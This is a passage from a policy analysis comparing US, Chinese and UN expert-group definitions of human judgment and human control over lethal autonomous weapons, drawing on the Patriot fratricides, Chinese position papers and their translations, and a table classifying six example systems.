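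The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defense, as their rules of engagement allowed.

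The symbol was wrong because the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were so broad that a Tornado descending to land matched them. The criteria were based on the many types available worldwide, but the inquiry thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The aircraft did not reply because its identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighboring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

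So the crew did make a conscious decision, but they had almost nothing independent to check the symbol against. The Army had also trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Commanders then tried to add human control. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017), by an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s, describes what followed. Units left their systems in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone could check again before any missile was fired. Some days later, radar interference caused a battalion's screens to show a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battalion's fire, wanting only to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were still in automatic mode,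 so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile, found a US Navy F-18 instead and killed its pilot.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews in both cases had done what their training taught them. Hawley, who had warned in a 1992 paper about using the automatic mode, concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. People are bad at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in correctly within seconds. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019) similarly warned CCW states that human supervision is not a complete solution, because operators tend to defer to machines and may lack a clear picture of events.

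Better crews alone might not have prevented the shoot-downs. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military software accidents, traces them to the way the Army and Raytheon developed the system, with little feedback from users until it was too late to change the design. Operational tests had shown that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or included it in operator training. The British inquiry's finding about waiting suggests that a more skeptical crew could have saved the Tornado. Still, the testers knew of the weakness while the crew had to answer for the shot, and the tracing condition rules out separating knowledge from responsibility in this way. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) concludes more generally that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely set by the time a system is fielded.

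Hawley writes that American air-defense systems had already worked for about twenty years under a formal rule of "positive human control", which nobody ever clearly defined. Developers and commanders felt they had met it if someone was sitting at the console.

### The American objection

The Patriot shoot-downs were failures by the American standard too, since the missiles hit aircraft that no commander meant to attack, but American officials draw a different lesson about what a rule should require. Meier told CCW states in 2016 that the United States shared other delegations' concern that "meaningful human control" was subjective and hard to understand. This objection is weak on its own, because the directive doesn't define "appropriate" either.

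The better argument is in the 2018 working paper, in which the United States says that the key issue is whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. The argument is roughly that the law of war requires commanders to strike only military targets and limit harm to civilians, so commanders who intend to obey it need weapons that reliably do what they intend. On this view, human control is valuable because it usually makes weapons more reliable in this sense. Where automation would make them more reliable still, a rule requiring more human control would lead to worse attacks.

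The paper's example of such automation is a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. It briefly takes control away from the pilot, but in doing so it carries out the pilot's intention to stay alive. In another paper, the United States (2019) argued that autonomy in weapons could similarly reduce civilian casualties and make it easier to investigate possible violations.

This argument has some historical support. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. *Machine Failing* recounts that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them like an attacker. People made the decision to fire, about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar. The display was partly to blame because it didn't show the rate of change in altitude,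 which the crew had to work out themselves. An automatic warning that the aircraft was climbing might have helped more than another human approval.

The aftermath of the Patriot incidents also shows that tighter human control can weaken a defense. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorization, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the order in effect took the Patriot out of the war, as Hawley puts it. Luckily, Iraq had no more ballistic missiles for it to stop. Hawley criticizes automation but accepts that a large missile attack could overwhelm operators who supervised too closely.

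The objection is strong against a rule that somebody must approve every shot or always be able to stop a weapon in flight. It is much weaker against the proposals of Roff and Moyes and of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, which do not require manual control. The tracking condition is quite close to the American demand that machines carry out human intentions, and a drone that fires at camouflage nets would meet neither.

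### Whether a decision at launch is enough

The American argument depends on the commander having an intention that covers what the weapon will encounter. In the valley, the commander intended to destroy rocket launchers but never considered whether to destroy one beside a school. The commander therefore formed no intention for the drone to carry out in that case, and if it fires anyway, the only human judgment behind the strike is a general one that launchers are worth destroying.

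Roff and Moyes likewise argue that a commander is less able to foresee the outcome when the weapon is less predictable, the surroundings more complex, the area wider or the time longer. To see the effect of time, suppose there is a 2 percent chance in any given hour that civilians will enter the valley. The chance that they appear at some point is about 6 percent during a three-hour search and about 77 percent during a three-day search. The commander could make the same careful decision at launch in both cases, but in the longer search the assumption that no civilians will appear would probably turn out to be false.

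Roff and Moyes also argue that requiring compliance with existing law is not enough. The law requires people to take precautions for each attack, but if states can call three days of strikes across a whole region a single attack, they can meet that requirement with one decision at the start. A requirement for human control would stop states from stretching the meaning of "attack" in this way as weapons gain range and endurance.

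The directive's limits on time and area give the United States a partial answer to Roff and Moyes's concern. Tight limits would address most of it. For example, a commander has little to foresee when a gun defends one ship for ten minutes. But the commander sets the limits, and the word "judgment" does not define how tight they must be.

Meier defended the term "judgment" because the human role runs through a weapon's development and use. A person can exercise judgment many times, from the first design review to the last order. Each judgment is a decision, and it can be a good one even if the weapon later does something unexpected. Control, by contrast, is a relation between people and what the weapon actually does, and it has to last for as long as the weapon can use force. A well-understood missile on a short flight can remain under control even if no one is operating it, because its users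 know what it will do.

Judgment and control can exist without each other. The officer who ordered the launchers to ready had exercised judgment by deciding not to fire yet, but the launcher fired anyway. The operator in the 2018 American paper who reflexively approves every recommended strike can stop each attack but makes no real decision about any of them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote a UN researcher who described "judgment" as the more passive word, which seems right for a promise between governments. When the trucks enter the valley, a government that has promised appropriate judgment can point to the commander's decision two hours earlier. A government that has promised meaningful control has to show that someone can still call off the drone, or that its design and limits will keep it from attacking the families on the road.

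## What China means by controllability and human control

In December 2016, two years into the Geneva talks, China called for a strict definition of the human role. *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review* (2016) rejected both the American phrase, "human judgement", and the campaigners' phrase, "meaningful human control", as "vague concepts". It didn't offer its own definition. China wanted CCW states to settle first how to measure levels of autonomy, and how autonomy differs from automation and remote control.

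China has since made "human control" its standard phrase, without the word "meaningful". China's fullest explanation of the phrase is in a 2022 working paper.

### From a treaty proposal to a definition

In its 2016 paper, China doubted that LAWS could tell soldiers from civilians, said they could not make proportionate decisions, and expected that it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for their use. It also expected them to make war cheaper and therefore more frequent. China thought national legal reviews of new weapons would not solve these problems, because the reviews vary from state to state and are not binding. It therefore supported a binding protocol on the use of LAWS, modeled on the CCW's 1995 protocol against blinding lasers. In 2017, Chinese delegates added that states should prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW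 Report*, a newsletter from a group that monitors disarmament talks.

China's April 2018 paper was more protective of the technology. Kania (2018), in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, points out that China no longer backed a binding protocol and asked only for full consideration of how general legal norms apply. China also warned against any "prejudged outcome" that might hold back AI. It defined LAWS by five characteristics: lethality, autonomy, impossibility of termination, indiscriminate effect and evolution. It recommended human-machine interaction, the CCW term for all human involvement from design to use, to keep weapons from escaping human control and killing indiscriminately.

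A few days later, on 13 April, the Chinese delegation nevertheless announced that it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) counted China among 26 states that supported a ban. But the delegation stressed that its ban would cover only use, so countries could still develop, build and stockpile the weapons. Kania observes that on the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

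### The clauses of the 2021 position paper

China's position paper of December 2021 covers military AI in general, whereas the earlier papers dealt only with LAWS. Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, submitted it to the next CCW review conference and called it China's first proposal to regulate military AI, as Xinhua (2021), the state news agency, reported. The human role comes up mainly in two of its eight policy paragraphs, on technological security and on research and development. In the official English text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs sets out these requirements:

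- **Reliability and controllability.** Countries need to keep improving "the security, reliability and manageability of AI technologies" and their own capacity to assess and manage AI security.
- **Human control.** Relevant weapon systems must be under human control.
- **Suspension.** Countries must make efforts to ensure "human suspension at any time".
- **Human-machine interaction.** Countries need to implement "necessary" interaction across a weapon's entire life cycle, after fully considering the combat environment and the weapon's characteristics.
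- **Responsibility.** Countries need to treat humans as finally responsible, set up a mechanism for accountability and train operators.

The clause on human control is the firmest, but the paper doesn't explain what counts as control, and the word "relevant" leaves unclear which weapons need it. The clause on suspension is more concrete because it describes what a person should be able to do and when. It is also weaker because it requires only efforts, so a country that tried and failed to build in a way to stop a weapon would still have met it.

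Like "appropriate" in the American directive, "necessary" in the Chinese text lets each government decide how much interaction a weapon needs. The instruction to consider the combat environment resembles the American argument that the right level of judgment varies with the setting. Since the interaction covers the weapon's whole life cycle, some of it may happen in a laboratory years before an attack. The criticism that the American standard is too elastic would also apply to this clause.

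Fast combat would make all these promises harder to keep. In *致命性自主武器全球治理中“人类控制”的联盟政治*, a paper from Tsinghua University in Beijing on the coalition politics of "human control", Zhu, Qiao-Franco and Su (2023) warn that AI could speed up battles beyond human reaction times. They think major powers may then hand more firing decisions to machines to keep their advantage. A government in that position could argue that very little interaction was "necessary", but it would struggle to argue that people could still suspend the weapon at any time.

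China has been less consistent about suspension than about control. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security by the Application* (2025), sent to the UN in April 2025, repeats the clauses on human control and final responsibility but omits the power to suspend. China's State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from November 2025, also omits it from the pages on military AI. Both documents cite the 2021 paper with approval, so China hasn't withdrawn the clause. Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026) reports that Shen, the current disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that weapons should remain under human control "at all times". That statement specifies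 when control applies but doesn't guarantee that someone can stop the weapon.

### The Chinese words and their translations

"Manageability" in the 2021 English text is probably a translation of the Chinese word for controllability. When Li presented the paper, he spoke of keeping AI 安全、可靠、可控, "safe, reliable and controllable", according to the Huanqiu news report *中国就规范人工智能军事应用发声!*. China's translators have since switched to "controllable". The April 2025 submission is the best source for comparing the English and Chinese terms, because China also issued it in Chinese as *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*. The first four terms below come from that document, and the last two from a Defense Ministry statement of March 2026.

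| Chinese | Literal sense | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| 可控 | can + control | controllable |
| 由人控制 | people control [it] | under human control |
| 最终责任主体 | final bearer of responsibility | final subject of responsibility |
| 以人为本 | taking people as the basis | people-centered |
| 由人主导 | people lead [it] | human primacy |
| 失控 | loss of control | technological runaway |

可控 ("controllable") describes a capacity, so a weapon can be controllable while nobody is controlling it. 由人控制 ("controlled by people") means that people are actually exercising control. China asks that AI technology be controllable and that people control the relevant weapons. The Chinese sentence on weapons is a little more direct than the English, since it calls on countries to ensure that people control the systems. Neither version specifies which people must do so, or which of the weapon's functions they must control.

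The word 安全 can cause a different misunderstanding, because it covers both safety from accidents and security against enemies. The English translation of the 2025 submission uses "secure" in one paragraph and "safety" in another. If American and Chinese officials jointly promised 安全 AI, the Americans might be thinking only of malfunctions and the Chinese of hackers as well.

The clause makes humans the 最终责任主体 ("ultimately responsible party"), which rules out holding the machine responsible for an attack. But its word for "human", 人类, can also mean humankind, so the clause doesn't specify whether the commander, the operator or the manufacturer is responsible.

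China avoids other countries' terms even though Chinese has ordinary equivalents for them. Zhu and colleagues write 人类判断 for "human judgement" and 有意义的人类控制 for "meaningful human control", but the 2025 submission contains neither phrase.

During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a reporter asked China's Defense Ministry about American demands for unrestricted military use of AI. Spokesperson Jiang Bin replied that people must keep the leading role and that all relevant weapons must be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). In the Chinese transcript, Tencent News' *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*, Jiang also criticized letting AI "excessively" (过度) influence decisions in war and letting algorithms hold the power of life and death. "Excessively" implies that some influence is acceptable. People can also lead a process in which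 machines do most of the work, so 由人主导 ("led by people") is a looser requirement than 由人控制 ("controlled by people").

China's November 2025 white paper says human control is needed "to prevent unauthorized actions". This is a concern about obedience, and the paper requires compliance with international humanitarian law separately. Kania explains that the PLA is the armed wing of the Communist Party, has a command culture that favors centralized control, and hesitates to give even its own people much autonomy. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum reflects a similar worry in calling for AI that respects the chain of command.

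### Unacceptable and acceptable autonomous weapons

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) divides autonomous weapons into two categories. States would prohibit the "unacceptable" ones and regulate the "acceptable" ones. China lists five basic characteristics of unacceptable weapons:

1. **Lethality.** The weapon has enough payload and means to kill.
2. **Autonomy.** No human intervenes or exercises control during the entire process of carrying out a task.
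3. **Impossibility of termination.** Once the weapon has started, nobody has any way to end the operation.
4. **Indiscriminate killing.** The weapon kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. **Evolution.** The weapon learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its functions and abilities beyond what humans expected.

These are nearly the same characteristics as in 2018, but China uses them differently. In 2018 they defined LAWS as a whole, so a weapon without them did not count as LAWS. In 2022 they described only the weapons that states should ban, and China accepted that other autonomous weapons need regulation too.

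China's text is ambiguous about whether a weapon must have all five characteristics. It introduces the list with "include but not limited to", so the list is open-ended. But the paragraph after the list proposes a legal ban, again modelled on the blinding-laser protocol, on weapons "with all of the five characteristics". The proposed ban would therefore exclude a weapon that lacks even one of them.

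The open-ended wording could make the ban wider or narrower. If states treated a new characteristic as a separate ground for prohibition, more weapons would be unacceptable. If they added it to the cumulative test, a weapon would need six characteristics instead of five, so fewer would be unacceptable. China doesn't explain which it intends. It encourages "more specific evaluation criteria" for autonomy and evolution, so it evidently regards those two as unfinished.

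A cumulative ban would add little to existing law, because a weapon that kills regardless of target would breach the duty of distinction even if it never learned and could be switched off.

The definition of acceptable weapons is more demanding, and is the closest China has come to the strict definition it wanted in 2016. Acceptable weapons may have a high degree of autonomy but are "always under human control". China explains this to mean that people can use the weapons in a secure, credible, reliable and manageable way and can suspend them at any time, and that the weapons comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions in military operations. Human control in this sense does not require a person to choose or approve each target.

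A weapon can fall into neither category. One example would be a weapon that nobody can stop after launch, but which attacks only military targets and never changes its own software. China's ban would not cover it, because it lacks two of the five characteristics. It would not count as acceptable either, because people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. The 2022 paper contains no rule for such weapons, and there may be many of them, because it is much easier to build a weapon without an off switch than one with all five characteristics.

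China proposes "tiered and categorized" regulation of acceptable weapons, with different rules for different scenarios and degrees of autonomy. It wants the CCW experts to distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones, and weapons used against equipment from those used against people. It also divides an attack into observation, orientation, decision and action, and argues that autonomy in some of these steps need not lead to indiscriminate effects. It therefore argues that general restrictions could undermine countries' legitimate defense.

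China leaves enforcement to each government. It says countries "should decide on their own specific measures" based on their national situation, and share experience through case studies and workshops. This is a change from 2016, when China argued that national weapons reviews could not solve the problem because they varied between states and were not binding. China also wrote in 2016 that LAWS could not make proportionate decisions, but in 2022 it accepted that highly autonomous weapons could comply with proportionality. It may have meant different weapons, since the 2016 paper never defined LAWS.

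### Whether China has backed meaningful human control

Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that China has consistently supported meaningful human control, holding to it as "a clear line" in its statements to the GGE. Mako takes "meaningful human control" to mean that humans keep sufficient oversight, judgment and accountability over a weapon's critical functions, particularly choosing and engaging targets.

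The Chinese papers cited here do not call for "meaningful human control". The 2016 paper gives that phrase as an example of a vague concept. The 2021 position paper, the 2022 working paper and the 2025 submission to the UN all call for human control, but without the word "meaningful". China's *Working paper* (2025), sent to the CCW states that November, refers to people-centered AI, compliance with IHL, and a balance between military needs and humanitarian concerns, but doesn't mention human control. Chinese delegates may have used the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control" in a meeting, but Mako quotes them as saying "always under human control".

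The substance also differs. None of these papers requires the user to know anything specific about the target or its surroundings, although such knowledge is central to the accounts by Article 36 and by Roff and Moyes. None singles out the choice of target as a human task. China's requirement that a weapon can be suspended at any time, however, was not in Article 36's original list and goes further than Horowitz and Scharre think reasonable. An operator who watches a Patriot battery in automatic mode and can stop it, but has no idea whether the symbols on the screen are correct, would satisfy China's wording on suspension. Hardly any advocate of meaningful human control would accept this arrangement. Mako similarly concludes later in the article that the Chinese approach fits "on the loop" supervision better than human approval of every target.

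American negotiators who relied on Mako's summary might expect China to agree to a sentence about meaningful human control, which the United States would resist. They might also overlook that China's 2016 objection applied equally to "human judgement", the core of the American standard. Chinese papers have been more favorable to the plain phrase "human control", partly because it commits China to less.

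### Principle or room for the PLA

One can read the five characteristics as a principled limit on the worst weapons, narrow enough for a treaty that requires consensus. Kania notes that in 2018 the United States, Russia, Israel, France and the United Kingdom all rejected proposals for a ban. A broad prohibition had no chance because each of them could block it. The blinding-laser protocol, which China cites in both 2016 and 2022, is similarly narrow, banning only lasers designed to blind people permanently. Zhu and colleagues call the protocol a kind of victory of moral politics over power politics, but warn that it does not show that states will agree to a complete ban on autonomous weapons.

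Chinese diplomats also dispute that their definition is narrow. In interviews with Qiao-Franco and Bode, two scholars of autonomous weapons, Chinese delegates argued that rapid progress could soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. If they believe that, a ban on such weapons is a reasonable precaution.

On a more suspicious reading, China has defined the weapons it would ban so narrowly that it can support a ban, embarrass its rivals and leave the PLA's programs untouched. Kania argues that a weapon would fall outside the definition if it had limited human involvement, could distinguish targets, or had a failsafe for malfunctions. The PLA's own 2011 dictionary of military terms uses a much broader concept, defining an AI weapon as one that uses AI to automatically pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets. Kania connects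 the ambiguity to the PLA's doctrine of legal warfare, which treats law partly as a means to delegitimize and restrict an opponent, and suggests that China may want to pressure democracies whose publics care about killer robots. Mako likewise thinks the position suits Beijing because it excludes many capabilities that China is developing.

The suspicious reading is right that the ban would cover little, but it would hardly restrain the United States either. A weapon that killed regardless of conditions and targets would already violate the Pentagon's directive. Any advantage for China therefore has to come from publicity rather than the ban itself, since the Pentagon publishes its rules and argues with Congress and American companies in the open, while the PLA discloses little. Jiang's statement in March 2026 shows how China can use its commitment to human control to criticize American policy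 without revealing anything about its own weapons.

China's treatment of acceptable weapons is better evidence for suspicion. A binding rule that people must always be able to suspend a weapon would restrict the PLA as well as its rivals, and China left it to each state's discretion. But this doesn't prove that China's commitment is insincere. Kania thinks the PLA is unlikely to release fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield, because the technology is brittle and commanders want assured control. Such self-interest would make China's promise to keep weapons under control easier to believe than a purely humanitarian motive would.

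China may also have no single strategy. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, argue that economic, scientific, military and diplomatic actors in China follow competing practices, which influence its position in conflicting ways. This fits the events of April 2018 quite well, when the diplomats proposed a ban on the same day that the air force advertised its swarm contest. China could make the principled reading much more convincing by agreeing to ban weapons with only some of the five characteristics, for example any lethal weapon that nobody can stop and that learns beyond its designers' expectations.

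### Waiting until conditions are ripe

China still supports a binding treaty on LAWS, but only at some later point. In a 2024 statement quoted by Mako, China described the timing as "when conditions are ripe". In October 2025, a Chinese delegate told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that China supports negotiations "when the conditions are mature". Both phrases probably translate the same Chinese idiom, 条件成熟. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025), states should first seek consensus on working characterizations of LAWS (provisional descriptions of the weapons) and on the scope of regulation.

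There is a decent argument for agreeing on definition and scope before negotiating. If states agree on a ban before they agree on what it covers, each could define its own weapons out of it. China has held since 2016 that definition and scope come first, but in 2016 it supported developing a protocol without stating, as it does now, that negotiations had to wait.

The condition also gives China a lot of control over the timetable. Consensus on a description of LAWS requires China's agreement, and many states find China's own description far too narrow. If China keeps insisting on all five characteristics and other states refuse, the condition will never be met. Any other government could cause the same deadlock by holding out for its preferred definition, so this is partly a fault of the CCW's consensus rule. But a government that wanted a treaty soon would have little reason to add a condition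 that any opponent could block.

China's CCW working paper of November 2025 shows how careful China has become. The English version describes the CCW as a platform for "exploring and agreeing on possible recommendations on options" concerning LAWS technologies. The Chinese version, *工作文件* (2025), calls it an important platform for regulating (规范) the military use of these technologies, which would lead a Chinese reader to think that regulation was under way in Geneva.

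The demand for ripe conditions applies only to a binding instrument, so China could still join a political declaration on human control. But China has been selective about such declarations too. At a 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, its delegation promoted "human-centered military artificial intelligence" and then declined to join the summit's declaration, as did the United States, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

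## Which weapons each definition covers

A promise of human control applies only to the weapons its definition covers. The United States, China and the Geneva experts define these weapons differently, partly because they use their definitions for different purposes.

The Department of Defense uses its definition in internal approval, mainly to decide which weapons need senior review. China's 2022 working paper proposes that states ban weapons with five characteristics: lethality, autonomy, impossibility of termination, indiscriminate killing and evolution. The Geneva description sets the scope of possible future rules, so a weapon can fall within it and still be lawful.

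On 4 September 2026, the GGE in Geneva adopted by consensus a final report that replaced the rolling text's description with a new one, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on an international law blog. The new description covers weapons and other technology that, operating together, can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by a human operator.

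Here is how six systems fare. China's list appears twice because the outcome depends on whether a banned weapon must have all five characteristics.

| System | US directive | China: all five needed | China: lethality plus any one other | GGE, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy, a drone that hunts radars | Autonomous; needs senior review | Not banned | Banned | Covered |
| Defensive gun with a human override | Supervised autonomous; usually exempt from senior review | Not banned | Not banned | Covered if it can hit crewed targets |
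| Swarm sent against tanks that scatter | Semi-autonomous at launch; disputable later | Not banned | Banned if nobody can intervene after launch | Covered |
| Strike drone that nobody can recall once jammed | Semi-autonomous if an operator chose the target | Not banned | Probably banned | Covered if it can choose targets itself |
| Weapon that learns in the field | Depends on who selects the targets | Banned only if it has the other four | Banned if it learns beyond human expectations | Covered if it can choose targets itself |
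| Software that proposes targets | Outside the directive | Not banned | Not banned | Probably not covered |

### The radar hunter and the defensive gun

The crew that launches a Harpy drone knows roughly where the enemy's radars are but doesn't pick one. The drone searches the area for radar signals and dives at a source that matches its settings. So people choose a category of target, and the machine finds a specific one. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that it is unsettled whether "selecting" a target means only the machine's step or both steps.

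The current US directive defines target selection as the "identification" of an individual target or a specific group. This suggests that the Harpy is autonomous, because its launch crew chooses radars as the category of target but not the individual radar. The 2012 text, quoted in Gubrud (2015), called selection a "determination", a word that fits a commander's decision better than a sensor's match. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), drafted in Geneva in December 2025, was more explicit, as its description of autonomous weapons covered a weapon even if a human operator had set the parameters of the target.

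China's ban would not cover the Harpy, which attacks only radars and doesn't learn. Whether the Harpy has China's second characteristic, autonomy, is less clear. Autonomy means that no human intervenes or exercises control during "the entire process of executing a task". If the task includes planning and launch, people take part in every attack and no weapon would count as autonomous. The clause only makes sense if the task begins when someone activates the weapon, but China doesn't specify when it begins.

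The Harpy would raise a legal problem even if every government agreed to permit it. Sari argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual object under attack, so a crew that has chosen only a category of target cannot fully meet it at launch. Some of the checking must happen after launch, and the drone may be the only thing present to do it.

Although a defensive gun is easier to keep under control, it is harder to classify. The American C-RAM system shoots down incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Brian Cox, a retired US Army lawyer, notes in the Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* that it can be semi-autonomous, supervised or autonomous depending on how its crew uses it. However, whether a weapon needs senior review depends on all the modes it can operate in, so C-RAM needs the exemption for supervised weapons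 that defend crewed bases to avoid that review.

The Geneva description also depends on what a weapon can do, so it would still cover a gun with an automatic mode even while a soldier approved every shot. But the description requires loss of life, and a mortar round has nobody on board, so a gun that can hit only mortar rounds might fall outside it. A gun that can also shoot down crewed aircraft is covered. Under China's test, the working override keeps the gun out of the banned class on either reading.

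Cox argues that people make the real targeting decision even when C-RAM fires automatically, because its programming reflects its engineers' judgment. Cox is right about where the criteria come from, but the argument would apply equally to the Harpy and to almost any machine running human-written code, so it can't distinguish autonomous weapons from others. The GGE in effect rejected this argument in its December draft by refusing to exclude weapons whose targets people had defined in advance.

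### The drone beyond recall and the drone that learns

Suppose an operator marks a military truck on a screen and sends a strike drone at it. Enemy jamming cuts the radio link when the drone is two kilometers from the truck. At 100 kilometers per hour, the drone needs another 72 seconds to reach it. If a bus full of civilians stops beside the truck in that time, nobody can call off the attack.

Under the directive, this drone is semi-autonomous because an operator selected the truck and the drone only homes in on it. Just Security reports that earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a selected target in this way after losing contact. A drone that looked for a new target once the link failed would no longer be semi-autonomous. Russia's V2U drone, deployed in February 2025, can reportedly find, choose and attack targets under jamming. The US directive distinguishes the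 two drones by who picked the target, regardless of whether anyone can stop the attack.

China's papers put much more weight on the power to stop a weapon, but they don't make clear how to treat a stop command that jamming has blocked. A banned weapon is one that offers "no way to terminate the operation" once it has started. If that refers to the design, the drone doesn't fit the description, because it has a stop command. If it refers to what people can do at the time, the drone fits whenever it flies near a strong enough jammer. China's definition of an acceptable weapon is stricter, since people must be able to suspend it "at any time". The drone therefore isn't acceptable, even if having a stop command keeps it from being banned.

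The December draft asked states to ensure that people could deactivate a weapon in time, or that the weapon could deactivate, neutralize or destroy itself. A drone that shut down automatically ten seconds after losing its link would meet that request and spare the people on the bus. It might not satisfy China's wording, which requires humans to do the suspending. It would also be much less useful in war, because an enemy could disable it by jamming the link.

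Learning in the field creates a different problem. A drone that updates its own software during a mission might learn to fly with a damaged rotor. But another, built to attack tanks, might learn that tanks often park beside fuel trucks and eventually start attacking the trucks, including civilian ones.

The directive's classes don't distinguish between these drones, but its testing rules might. Testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", and forces must be able to reprogram a weapon quickly. A substantial change to the algorithm can also require new senior approval. These rules work well when engineers release a new version between missions. But a drone that rewrites its own targeting rules in flight would change before anyone could retest it, so officials would have to judge in advance what it might learn.

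China's fifth characteristic, evolution, is closer to the problem, since it concerns learning that goes beyond human expectations. It would probably cover the drone that learned to attack fuel trucks but not the one with the damaged rotor. But China doesn't specify whose expectations count. A manufacturer could keep its drone out of the category by predicting that the drone would widen its own list of targets, although the prediction wouldn't make the drone any safer.

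The December draft had a better test, under which states should ensure that a weapon could not significantly modify its mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention. An inspector could apply this test by comparing the targets a commander authorized with those the weapon attacked, without having to determine what anyone had expected.

### All five characteristics or any one

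In logical terms, the ban that China proposes works like this:

banned = lethal **and** autonomous **and** impossible to terminate **and** indiscriminate **and** evolving

The ban covers only weapons that have all five characteristics, so a weapon that lacks even one falls outside the ban, however dangerous the other four make it.

The impossibility of termination is usually the easiest characteristic in China's definition to remove from a weapon, because many drones already carry a radio receiver that could accept a stop command. Teaching a weapon to tell soldiers from civilians is very hard. A drone that kills everyone it finds, with no human involved, and learns new ways of doing so would fall outside China's banned class if it had a working stop command, even if nobody ever used it.

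The class is so narrow that it excludes even a simple anti-personnel landmine. A mine is lethal, acts without human intervention, can't be switched off remotely, and injures whoever steps on it, but it has only four of the characteristics because it doesn't learn. China would probably call a mine automatic rather than autonomous, and other rules deal with mines. Still, a robot could have the same four characteristics and escape the ban because it doesn't learn.

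The opposite reading, under which any one characteristic makes a weapon unacceptable, would ban 31 of the 32 combinations. China can't want this, because lethality alone would then rule out a rifle, and China insists in its paper that the CCW is not intended to prohibit all conventional weapons.

A more reasonable version would treat lethality as a precondition and ban any lethal weapon with at least one of the other four characteristics. That would cover 15 of the 16 lethal combinations. It would ban the Harpy, because nobody intervenes after launch, and any lethal weapon that learned beyond expectations, even if its operators could always stop it. But it would also ban many ordinary homing missiles that nobody can recall, and China, the United States and most other military powers would not give those up.

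The useful possibilities are in between, such as a ban on lethal weapons that are both impossible to terminate and evolving. This ban would cover four of the 32 combinations, since the weapon could also be autonomous, indiscriminate, both or neither. It would not cover the Harpy or existing homing missiles. A weapon with a stop command would also be exempt, though governments could require the command to work under jamming.

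Such a ban would also add more to existing law than China's version, which covers only weapons that have all five characteristics. One of the five is indiscriminate effect, and humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so China's version would not outlaw any attack that is now lawful.

China's version could still have an effect outside the battlefield. Governments could agree not to build, sell or store these weapons, and a treaty that names a category of weapon can stigmatize it before anyone uses one. China's 2022 paper refers only to prohibiting the weapons, without specifying which activities, and in 2018 its diplomats wanted to ban use alone. The GGE's December draft went further, with a call for states to refrain from making or stockpiling LAWS that cannot comply with humanitarian law. The chair later removed a paragraph that covered manufacturing, which Austria and Brazil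 regretted, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the September session.

The December draft also needed only one ground to prohibit a weapon. Either the weapon was inherently indiscriminate, or states could not anticipate and limit its effects as humanitarian law requires. The draft might prohibit the drone that learned to attack fuel trucks on the second ground, even if the drone had a stop command. Gerald Mako notes for the Lieber Institute that under China's scheme, weapons outside the banned class could still fail to distinguish civilians reliably. Each country would have to identify those weapons through its own legal reviews, and China discloses very little about its reviews.

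### The scattered tanks and the "specific target group"

The American definition also has a loophole. A weapon meant to engage only a "specific target group" that an operator has selected counts as semi-autonomous, so it avoids senior review. The more loosely officials define the group, the more searching the weapon can do without losing that classification.

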